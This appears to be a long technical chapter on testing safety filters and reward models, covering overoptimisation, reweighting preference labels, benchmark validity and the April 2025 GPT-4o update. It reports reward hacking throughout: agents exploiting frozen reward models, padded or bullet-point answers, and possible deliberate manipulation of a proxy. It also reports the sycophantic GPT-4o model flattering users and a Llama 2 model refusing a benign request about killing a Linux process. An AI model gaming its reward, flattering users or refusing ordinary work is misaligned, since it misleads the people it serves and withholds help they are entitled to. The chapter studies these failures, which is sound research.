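Sampling is the most laborious part of testing a filter on a new model's outputs. Labelling the outputs that the filter flags is enough to estimate its precision, but estimating recall also requires labels for unflagged outputs, and a safe model produces very few harmful ones. A random sample of 10,000 outputs with a harm rate of 0.1% would contain about ten harmful outputs. If the filter catches nine of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Testers can get a more precise estimate by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and weighting the results to match real traffic, as long as they also label enough low-scoring outputs to find harmful ones that the filter confidently rated as safe.

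The labels must also be accurate. Three annotators judged each response in Rao and colleagues' test set, and their agreement on harm was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If annotators wrongly mark 2% of harmless outputs as harmful, they make this error twice as often as a filter with a 1% false positive rate. Testers can reduce the problem by having several people label each flagged output and settle disagreements using a written policy. They also need new samples after each update to the chat model.

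## Reward models as the policy moves away from their training data

Unlike a typical safety filter, a reward model used in training changes the chat model's weights, and so helps determine the text it will later score. If developers keep the reward model fixed during training, the mismatch tends to grow, because each round makes the chat model produce more of the responses that the reward model scores too highly.

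### How training finds the errors

A reward model's score can be treated as the response's true quality plus a positive or negative error. Some responses score well because they are good, and others because the error is positive. The reinforcement learning update depends only on the score, so it makes both kinds more common. The next batch then contains a larger share of overrated responses, and training repeats the step on that batch.

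Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let $q$ be a response's quality, $e$ the error and $s = q + e$ the score. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[q] - \mathbb{E}[e]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

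Suppose quality and error both average zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25. Expected quality is then 0.8 times the score, so a response that scores 1 has an expected quality of 0.8, and one that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. The overestimate triples from 0.2 to 0.6, although the reward model hasn't changed.

In this simple case, however, harder selection always improves quality, although by less than the score rises. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors are worse on the responses that training moves the policy toward, which is likely when those kinds of response are rare in the labelled data.

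Suppose one answer in 10,000 has an odd feature that makes the reward model score it 0.5 too high, and all answers otherwise score the same. A dataset of 10,000 labelled pairs would contain about two such answers. With the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{0.5/0.05}$, or about 22,000, so the feature appears in 69% of answers. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the change raises the average score by 0.34 and the penalty by only about 0.29. Actual training may never sample the feature often enough to reinforce it, but a long run samples many answers.

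### The frozen reward model in Atari

The classic demonstration comes from video games, where a reward model's predictions can be checked against the true score. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the game score. A reward model predicted the reward from the screen, with the score blacked out. It learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments a program made the comparisons using the real score, so the labels matched the true objective.

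Normally the agent and the reward model learned together. The team kept sampling clips of the agent's latest play and collected up to 6,800 labels over 50 million steps. For the demonstration, they took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained alongside their reward models, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step.

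In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward kept climbing while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that earned no points. Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the problem to timing. The reward models tracked the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones, and an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. When new labels arrived during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common.

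The labels came from the true score, and the same reward model had come from a successful run with the first agent, so annotators' mistakes or a reward model that had never worked can't explain the collapse. But the collapse occurred in three of the nine games, and the published training curves show one run per game. Training with fresh labels also produced temporary drops in score as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The experiment shows that a reward model can work for one agent and fail badly for the next, but not how often this happens.

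Leike and colleagues reproduced one of these curves in their research agenda. They considered distribution shift a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a broken policy if the reward model still works.

### The overoptimisation curves

The Atari experiments show the collapse but give no rule for when to stop training. Gao and colleagues looked for such a rule in language models. Measuring real quality at many points in training would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, held back a tenth, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure the actual gain.

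The gold score first rose and then fell, following a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-N selection and the second for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the average gold score minus the starting policy's average. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The team fitted both coefficients to the data, and they depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of labelled data.

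For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the number of candidates $N$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Choosing from 16 candidates gives a divergence of 1.8, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. Beyond that, adding candidates makes the chosen answer worse on average. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula for this curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, because it implies an infinite slope there.

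The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed useful as the policy moved further away. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the proxies substantially, whereas going over the same labels four times did not help. Policy size made surprisingly little difference, with the 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameter policies peaking at almost the same divergence, though the team tested only these two sizes.

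Two of the findings limit how a developer can use KL divergence. Reinforcement learning required a much larger divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a safe limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't yield a better policy at any given divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

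Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, which makes $\beta$ a rough measure of how much mismatch affects a reward model. But the gold model is also a reward model with the same kind of architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the preferences recorded in the labels and what people want. The researchers warned that the curves might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy. They thought their own policies were too weak to do this, but developers in 2026 can't assume the same of theirs.

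### What later work added

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

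Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards and prove that no method of using the labels can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are plausible answers to a given prompt. $p$ reflects how much labels collected for one prompt help with another. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $pM$ is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, and the labels provide no further information to a policy that moves beyond that. Ten times as many labels would raise the logarithm only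 to 9.9 and the maximum gain by 14%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit the peak gain with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, the square-root form fit significantly better than the others. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

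The safe distance grows very slowly with the amount of data, so collecting more labels of the same kind is an inefficient way to support longer training. But the team didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning. They only selected or reweighted responses sampled from the original model, which avoids the gradual drift of a real training run. The theory also assumes that rewards are independent across responses, whereas a real reward model can make the same mistake about thousands of responses that share a feature such as padding. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain how far quality falls after the peak.

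### Reweighting the old labels

If the labeled responses differ too much from what the current policy writes, a developer could sample new responses from that policy and pay people to compare them. Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit from the labels they already had.

The argument begins with an inconsistent estimate, which converges to the wrong answer no matter how much data is collected. Suppose a reward model has limited capacity and can be fitted with only one of two settings. In the example of plain and padded answers, setting A would err on 5% of plain answers and 40% of padded ones, while setting B would err on 15% and 20%.

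| | Error on the old policy's answers (90% plain) | Error on the current policy's answers (50% plain) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Setting B | 15.5% | 17.5% |

Fitting to the old policy's answers selects A, however many labels there are, although B is better for the current policy.

Importance weighting corrects the choice by making each old answer count as often as the current policy would produce it. With $\pi_0$ again as the old policy, $\pi_t$ as the current one and $\ell$ as the error, the average error under the current policy is

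$$\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\ell(y) \;=\; \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\ell(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's answers, with each error multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the example, plain answers get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and padded ones a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error of setting A is

$$0.9 \times 0.56 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 40\% = 22.5\%,$$

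which is its error on the current policy. For B the result is 17.5%, so a weighted fit picks B without a single new label.

A reward model learns from pairs, and the old policy wrote both responses. The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each response, times the probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Only the policy has changed, so the prompt and annotator terms cancel from the ratio, leaving

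$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_t(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying the Bradley-Terry loss on each pair by $w$ and minimising the average gives a consistent estimate, meaning that the fitted reward model approaches the best available one for the current policy as the number of labels grows.

However, the weights make the estimate noisier. A pair of padded answers has a weight of 25, and a pair of plain ones has a weight of 0.31. Under the old policy, both answers are padded in only 1% of pairs, yet those pairs account for a quarter of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted pairs give an estimate about as precise as 1,300 unweighted ones would. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a maximum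 weight of 25 could require 625 times as many pairs as equal weights of 1 for the same guarantee.

The problem is much worse for real text, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the ratio for one response is about 130, and for a pair of such responses it is over 17,000. A few pairs would then dominate the fit. Weighting also can't supply labels for kinds of answers that the old policy never wrote.

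### What the correction achieved

To limit the noise, Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their language experiments, which turns the pair weight of 17,000 into 1.01. They also used a related technique that mixes the two policies' probabilities in the denominator. These changes bring back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove, and the proof of consistency no longer applies to the method they ran.

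They ran up to three rounds, each time refitting the reward model with the new weights and then training the policy on 100,000 samples. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human annotators for both the training labels and the final comparison. The table gives the share of answers that this model preferred to a reference answer. The standard method is PPO for all but the largest model, which uses GRPO, a related method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

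| Task and policy | Standard method | DPO | Corrected reward model, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

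The gains on summaries are large. On the chatbot task they are only about three points over the standard method, and chance could account for them because each result comes from one run. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the annotator and judge for a summarisation policy, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The benefit therefore isn't limited to one gold model, but no people judged the results.

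It's less clear that the weights deserve the credit. The method also changes the KL penalty. Standard training penalises distance from the original policy, while the corrected method penalises distance from the policy at the start of each round, so the policy can travel further in total. The team tested this change separately on summaries:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a moving KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
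| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement, without any correction to the reward model. The difference between 67.5% and 68.6% is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the full method. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method did. The comparison also lacks a run that refits the reward model with every weight set to one, which would show whether the weights matter. Because the weights are so close to one, I expect much of the benefit to come from something else, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

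Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted only as a way of stopping training early. These results complicate that finding, because the choice of policy to measure distance from mattered. Developers can therefore tune that choice as well as the strength of the penalty.

The correction needs the original policy's probability for every labelled response, because that is the denominator of the weight. A developer that sampled the responses from its own model can compute this probability, but many preference datasets mix responses from people, closed commercial models and models whose exact version nobody recorded. Weighted Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO, leaves out the denominator and uses only the current policy's probabilities. In the plain and padded example, these are 0.5 and 0.5, so both kinds of answer get the same weight and the estimate stays at 8.5%. Ackermann and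 colleagues show that leaving out the denominator is correct only if the original policy gave every response equal probability. The method still often did better than ordinary DPO in their experiments, which again suggests that a method can help without making the correction that motivated it.

### Three links that can break

Even a reward model that stays accurate on the current policy's responses may not lead to a better product. Lambert and Calandra divide training from human feedback into three processes: fitting the reward model, training the policy, and evaluating the result. They say developers tend to assume that these improve together, and they call the failure of this assumption objective mismatch. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but its division of the problem is useful because each link between the processes calls for a different check.

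The link between the reward model and policy training breaks when the policy exploits errors in the score, as in the Atari games and the overoptimisation curves. Lambert and Calandra add a less obvious cause, which is that engineers often search for settings that make training stable and the reward rise smoothly. This favours runs that raise the score, whether or not it reflects quality. A reward model that is easy to optimise can therefore look better than one that tracks quality more closely.

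A reward model can also be poorly matched to the evaluation. Developers choose it for its agreement with held-out labels, which come from a fixed set of prompts and annotators. Users may ask different things or care about different qualities. If annotators reward caution, for example, the reward model can learn to prefer refusals and still score well on their labels. Lambert and Calandra mention a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill".

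The remaining link is between policy training and evaluation. Reward can rise while the model loses an ability that the reward model doesn't measure, or while a benchmark doesn't detect a change that users notice at once. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to the problem but is the easiest to observe, since a developer can plot evaluation results against reward throughout training. If the two diverge, something has gone wrong, but the plot won't show whether the error is in the reward model or the benchmark.

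DPO combines the reward model and the policy, which simplifies the first link, but the developer still has to decide which preferences to collect and how to evaluate the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known recent failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, acknowledges that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That account is the main source for what happened inside the company.

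OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

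Before release, the new model did well in offline tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the offline tests and the user trial.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the figures look good.

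People often describe the episode as overoptimisation, but on OpenAI's account the clearer fault was the choice and weighting of signals. A system can become more sycophantic with no mismatch at all. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 above. Suppose also that both are perfectly accurate about what they measure. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer ends up 0.10 behind. With equal weights, it ends up 0.05 ahead. For a model that starts out flattering in 10% of answers, the best policy at $\beta = 0.05$ would flatter in about 1.5% of answers under the first weighting and 23% under the second. (OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

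Mismatch may have made the flattery worse. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data presumably came from conversations with earlier versions of the model, which flattered less, so a reward signal fitted to that data could have overrated the stronger flattery that appeared during training. But OpenAI reports no measurement of this, and its explanation doesn't depend on it. There is better evidence that evaluation failed, since the model passed its tests and none of them measured its main fault.

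Checking whether the thumbs signal still predicted users' reactions to the new model's answers would help separate the two explanations. If the signal had become less accurate, fresh feedback on those answers might have repaired it. If it was still accurate, fresh feedback would have trained the next model to flatter too, because users in the trial liked the new model's answers.

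## Measuring the fit between a reward model and a given policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, a set of prompts with good and bad responses collected in advance. But the reward model is then used to train a particular policy, whose responses may be quite different from those in the benchmark. The direct test is to run the training and evaluate the resulting policy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* that a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so teams skip this test for most changes to a reward model or do only a short run. Researchers have looked for measurements that predict the result with less compute.

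### Ten policies and ten reward models

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this fit in *It Takes Two*. They built ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality from Llama 2 7B, training the policies on up to 10,000 examples and the reward models on up to 100,000 preference pairs. The data came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They then trained every policy against every reward model for 200 PPO steps and had GPT-4 score the resulting answers out of ten.

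Better policies and better reward models gave better results up to a point, after which improving either one made no difference. Lu and colleagues call this saturation. They thought it happened because the reward model misjudged what the policy wrote, and they tested this with human annotators. It could also have happened because 200 steps is a short run, or because marks out of ten may not separate good models.

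Annotators with computing expertise compared the best and fifth-best policies' answers to 1,000 prompts without knowing which policy produced each answer. The best reward model disagreed with them about 40% of the time. The abstract gives 35%, but 40% has better support because the main text gives approximately 40% and an appendix gives an agreement rate of 60.5%.

Most of that 40% is ordinary inaccuracy. The appendix lists a score of 66.1, which is almost certainly the reward model's accuracy on its own test pairs. (The column labels appear to be swapped, since the policies were marked out of ten.) If so, the error rate was about 34% on the test pairs and about 40% on the policies' answers, a mismatch of about 6 percentage points. With a 70-billion-parameter base model, test accuracy rose to 67.6% but agreement with the annotators stayed at 60.4%, widening the gap to about 7 points. Some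 of the gap may come from harder comparisons, if the two policies' answers were closer in quality than those in the test pairs.

Lu and colleagues then removed the prompts on which the reward model's judgments differed from the annotators' and trained the policy again. It improved significantly. Since few developers can pay people to check every training prompt, the team looked for an automatic substitute.

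### The SEAM score

The substitute, SEAM, needs a good reference answer $y^*$ to each prompt $x$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$. It adds up the reward model's mistakes, weighted by how likely the policy $\pi$ is to write each worse answer:

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi(y_i\mid x)\,\max\{r(x,y_i) - r(x,y^*),\ 0\}.$$

The second factor is zero when the reward model ranks the pair correctly. Otherwise it is the margin by which the worse answer wins.

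SEAM has three versions, which differ in where the worse answers come from. The contrast version uses good answers to 30 similar but different questions, the GPT version has GPT-4 write 30 poor answers, and the adversarial version uses software that alters answers until the reward model overrates them.

Lu and colleagues remove the prompts with the lowest scores, even though a high score indicates a problem according to the formula. They do this because they compute the score differently. The probability of a whole answer shrinks rapidly with length, so they replace it with the log-probability divided by the length, which is negative. The worst misjudgements therefore give the lowest scores. For example, if an answer has an average log-probability of −2, overrating it by 0.5 contributes −1 and overrating it by 1.5 contributes −3.

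The logarithm also makes the same mistake count for more on an unlikely answer than on a likely one, which is the reverse of the original formula. Overrating an answer by 0.5 contributes −4.5 if its average log-probability is −9, but only −1 if it is −2. This may have hurt the adversarial version, which was the least effective of the three. Its answers had average log-probabilities between −9 and −10, compared with about −2 to −3 for the other two. Lu and colleagues attribute its weaker results to its unnatural answers, which don't represent what the policy writes.

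Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of prompts from the training data improved performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The GPT version worked best. Using the low-scoring prompts to generate extra training data for both models improved performance by 4% over standard augmentation.

SEAM may not measure the fit of a particular pair. Lu and colleagues compared the lowest-scoring 20% of prompts for three pairs of policy and reward model, and any two of these lists shared 64% to 72% of their prompts, compared with 20% for two random lists. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect difficult prompts, or weaknesses common to models built from the same base and data. SEAM also only ranks the prompts, without giving a threshold for a good fit.

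### RewardBench 2 and best-of-N selection

Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five, a reward model is counted as correct if it scores the one correct response above the three incorrect ones, so random guessing would score 25%.

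The best-of-N test used prompts from seven standard tests and candidate answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. Across the 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers selected, so a developer can rely on the benchmark for best-of-N.

Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak chat model for this because stronger ones got so many of the 16 candidate answers right that the choice among them revealed little about the reward model. So the 0.87 applies when many of the candidate answers are wrong, and the choice of reward model may matter less for a developer with a stronger policy.

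### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The prompts for PPO came from the Tulu preference data, a set of 270,000 comparisons. Some of the reward models were trained on this set, some on a collection called Skywork, and some on both.

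| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

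The nine reward models in the first row differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO differed by at most 1.2 points. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. Above a modest level of accuracy, further improvement made no visible difference to the policy, much as Lu and colleagues had found.

The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 and the best results in best-of-N, yet training against them barely improved the policy, even with a weaker KL penalty. They also scored highest on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench, another accuracy test, so the mismatch isn't specific to RewardBench 2.

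A single correlation coefficient would hide all this. Calculated from the published results, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is +0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three deliberately poor reward models. Benchmarks are good at identifying reward models too poor for anyone to use, and a study that includes enough of those will report a high correlation.

### What one starting policy leaves open

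Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should share the policy's lineage. Some of the runs differ only in the model the reward model was built from, so they can be compared fairly cleanly. With the Tulu data and the same training settings, the Tulu-based reward models led to results of 59.5 and 60.3, and the Llama-based one to 56.4. With both datasets, the results were 60.4 for Tulu and 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama. Building the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu thus lowered the result by about 3 to 6 points.

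But the policy was Tulu every time, so reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct may be bad for PPO whatever the policy. Training a Llama 3.1 8B Instruct policy against both kinds of reward model would test this. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should work better for that policy.

The difference in lineage was also small. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team left out less closely related reward models because PPO is harder to implement when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers (the component that splits text into tokens). A developer therefore can't use the experiment to predict how, say, a Qwen-based reward model would work with a Llama-based policy. Two of the successful reward models came from a later version of Tulu that had already gone through reinforcement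 learning, so an exact match with the policy evidently isn't necessary.

PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the score a response will get before the response is finished. Developers often initialize this network from the reward model, as Lu and colleagues did. Changing the reward model then also changes the value network, and either change might cause a bad result.

The effect of the training prompts is smaller and harder to interpret. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data did 1 to 4 points worse than the nine in the first row. However, switching to Skywork data changed the responses and the source of the labels as well as the prompts. The Tulu data included responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, along with the prompts used for PPO.

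Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run across several settings. This is a fair way to compare how good a policy each reward model can produce, but it can miss a policy that collapses later in training.

Their practical advice is to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to one's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. That is good advice whichever explanation is right, since the matched reward models worked and the recipe costs little compared with training the policy. (A reward model may also inherit biases from its base model, which is a separate reason to choose the base with care.)

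### Similar scores, different policies

Later studies found the same problem without changing lineage so deliberately. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before choosing between two responses. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The team then used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

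Lai and colleagues suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reasons. In their example, a reward model correctly picks a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements learns to write bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each reward model's reasons with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, the reasons were wrong for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

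They then counted a choice as correct only if its reasons were also right. This stricter score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' results, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. These figures come from just a few reward models with very similar accuracy (73% to 76% on one benchmark), so accuracy was likely to correlate weakly. The team had also trained some of the reward models to give the right reasons. Lineage may also have affected the results, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. Still, the collapse with RRM-32B is hard to dismiss, and no accuracy score predicted it.

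Best-of-N results don't reliably predict the outcome of training either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed similarly in best-of-N, but two of them led to rapid degradation under PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy further from the reward model's training data. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also describes reward models that were competitive in preference tests but did much worse when used for training.

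In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 report from Nvidia, training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the score mostly by making answers longer, whereas training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept the length stable and gave better results. The team found RewardBench scores useful as a general guide but concluded that how easily a policy could exploit the reward model in this way mattered more.

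A newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), has not solved the problem. It measures whether reward models can recognise what an individual user wants. The paper ranks six reward models by benchmark accuracy and again by the quality of the policies trained on them with PPO. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. With best-of-N instead of PPO, the new benchmark's correlation was 0.26. With six reward models, a random ranking would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy but none for the correlation. The policy also had only half a billion parameters.

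### Reward variance

Accuracy records only which response gets the higher score and ignores the size of the difference. Reinforcement learning depends on that size. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, therefore studied reward variance, which measures how far apart the reward model scores a policy's own responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

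where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt $x$.

Suppose a policy writes one of two answers, each half the time. One reward model scores the better answer 0.9 and the worse one 0.1. The average is 0.5, each score is 0.4 away from it, and the variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. A second reward model scores them 0.52 and 0.50, so each score is 0.01 from the average and the variance is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. Both models rank the answers correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%.

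The policy learns much more slowly from the second reward model. If the policy has one adjustable logit for each answer, the gradient for the better answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second, so the first step is 40 times smaller. Training longer wouldn't fully fix this, because the KL penalty also limits how far the policy can eventually move. At $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under the second reward model would give the better answer only 60% of the time, while the best policy under the first would give it almost always.

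Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. The drop in variance from 0.16 to 0.0001, a factor of 1,600, therefore raises the minimum time about twelvefold, and the real slowdown can be greater. The result holds for both true quality and the reward model's score.

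Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. In one, the policy improves arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model, but quickly with an almost entirely inaccurate one that scores a good response far above the rest. The other shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, even when the policies are equally good at the start.

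For example, suppose a reward model gives polite answers 1 and rude answers 0. For a policy that is rude half the time, the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For one that is rude once in 1,000 answers, it is about 0.001. Because this reward model scores only politeness, the second policy has little left to learn from it.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without making the reward model more useful. When the variance is low, random noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and rescaling amplifies the noise as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues therefore sampled 10 responses to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation before comparing the models. The reward variance is then roughly the share of the total variance that lies between responses to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts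 and doesn't help choose a response.

### Testing reward variance

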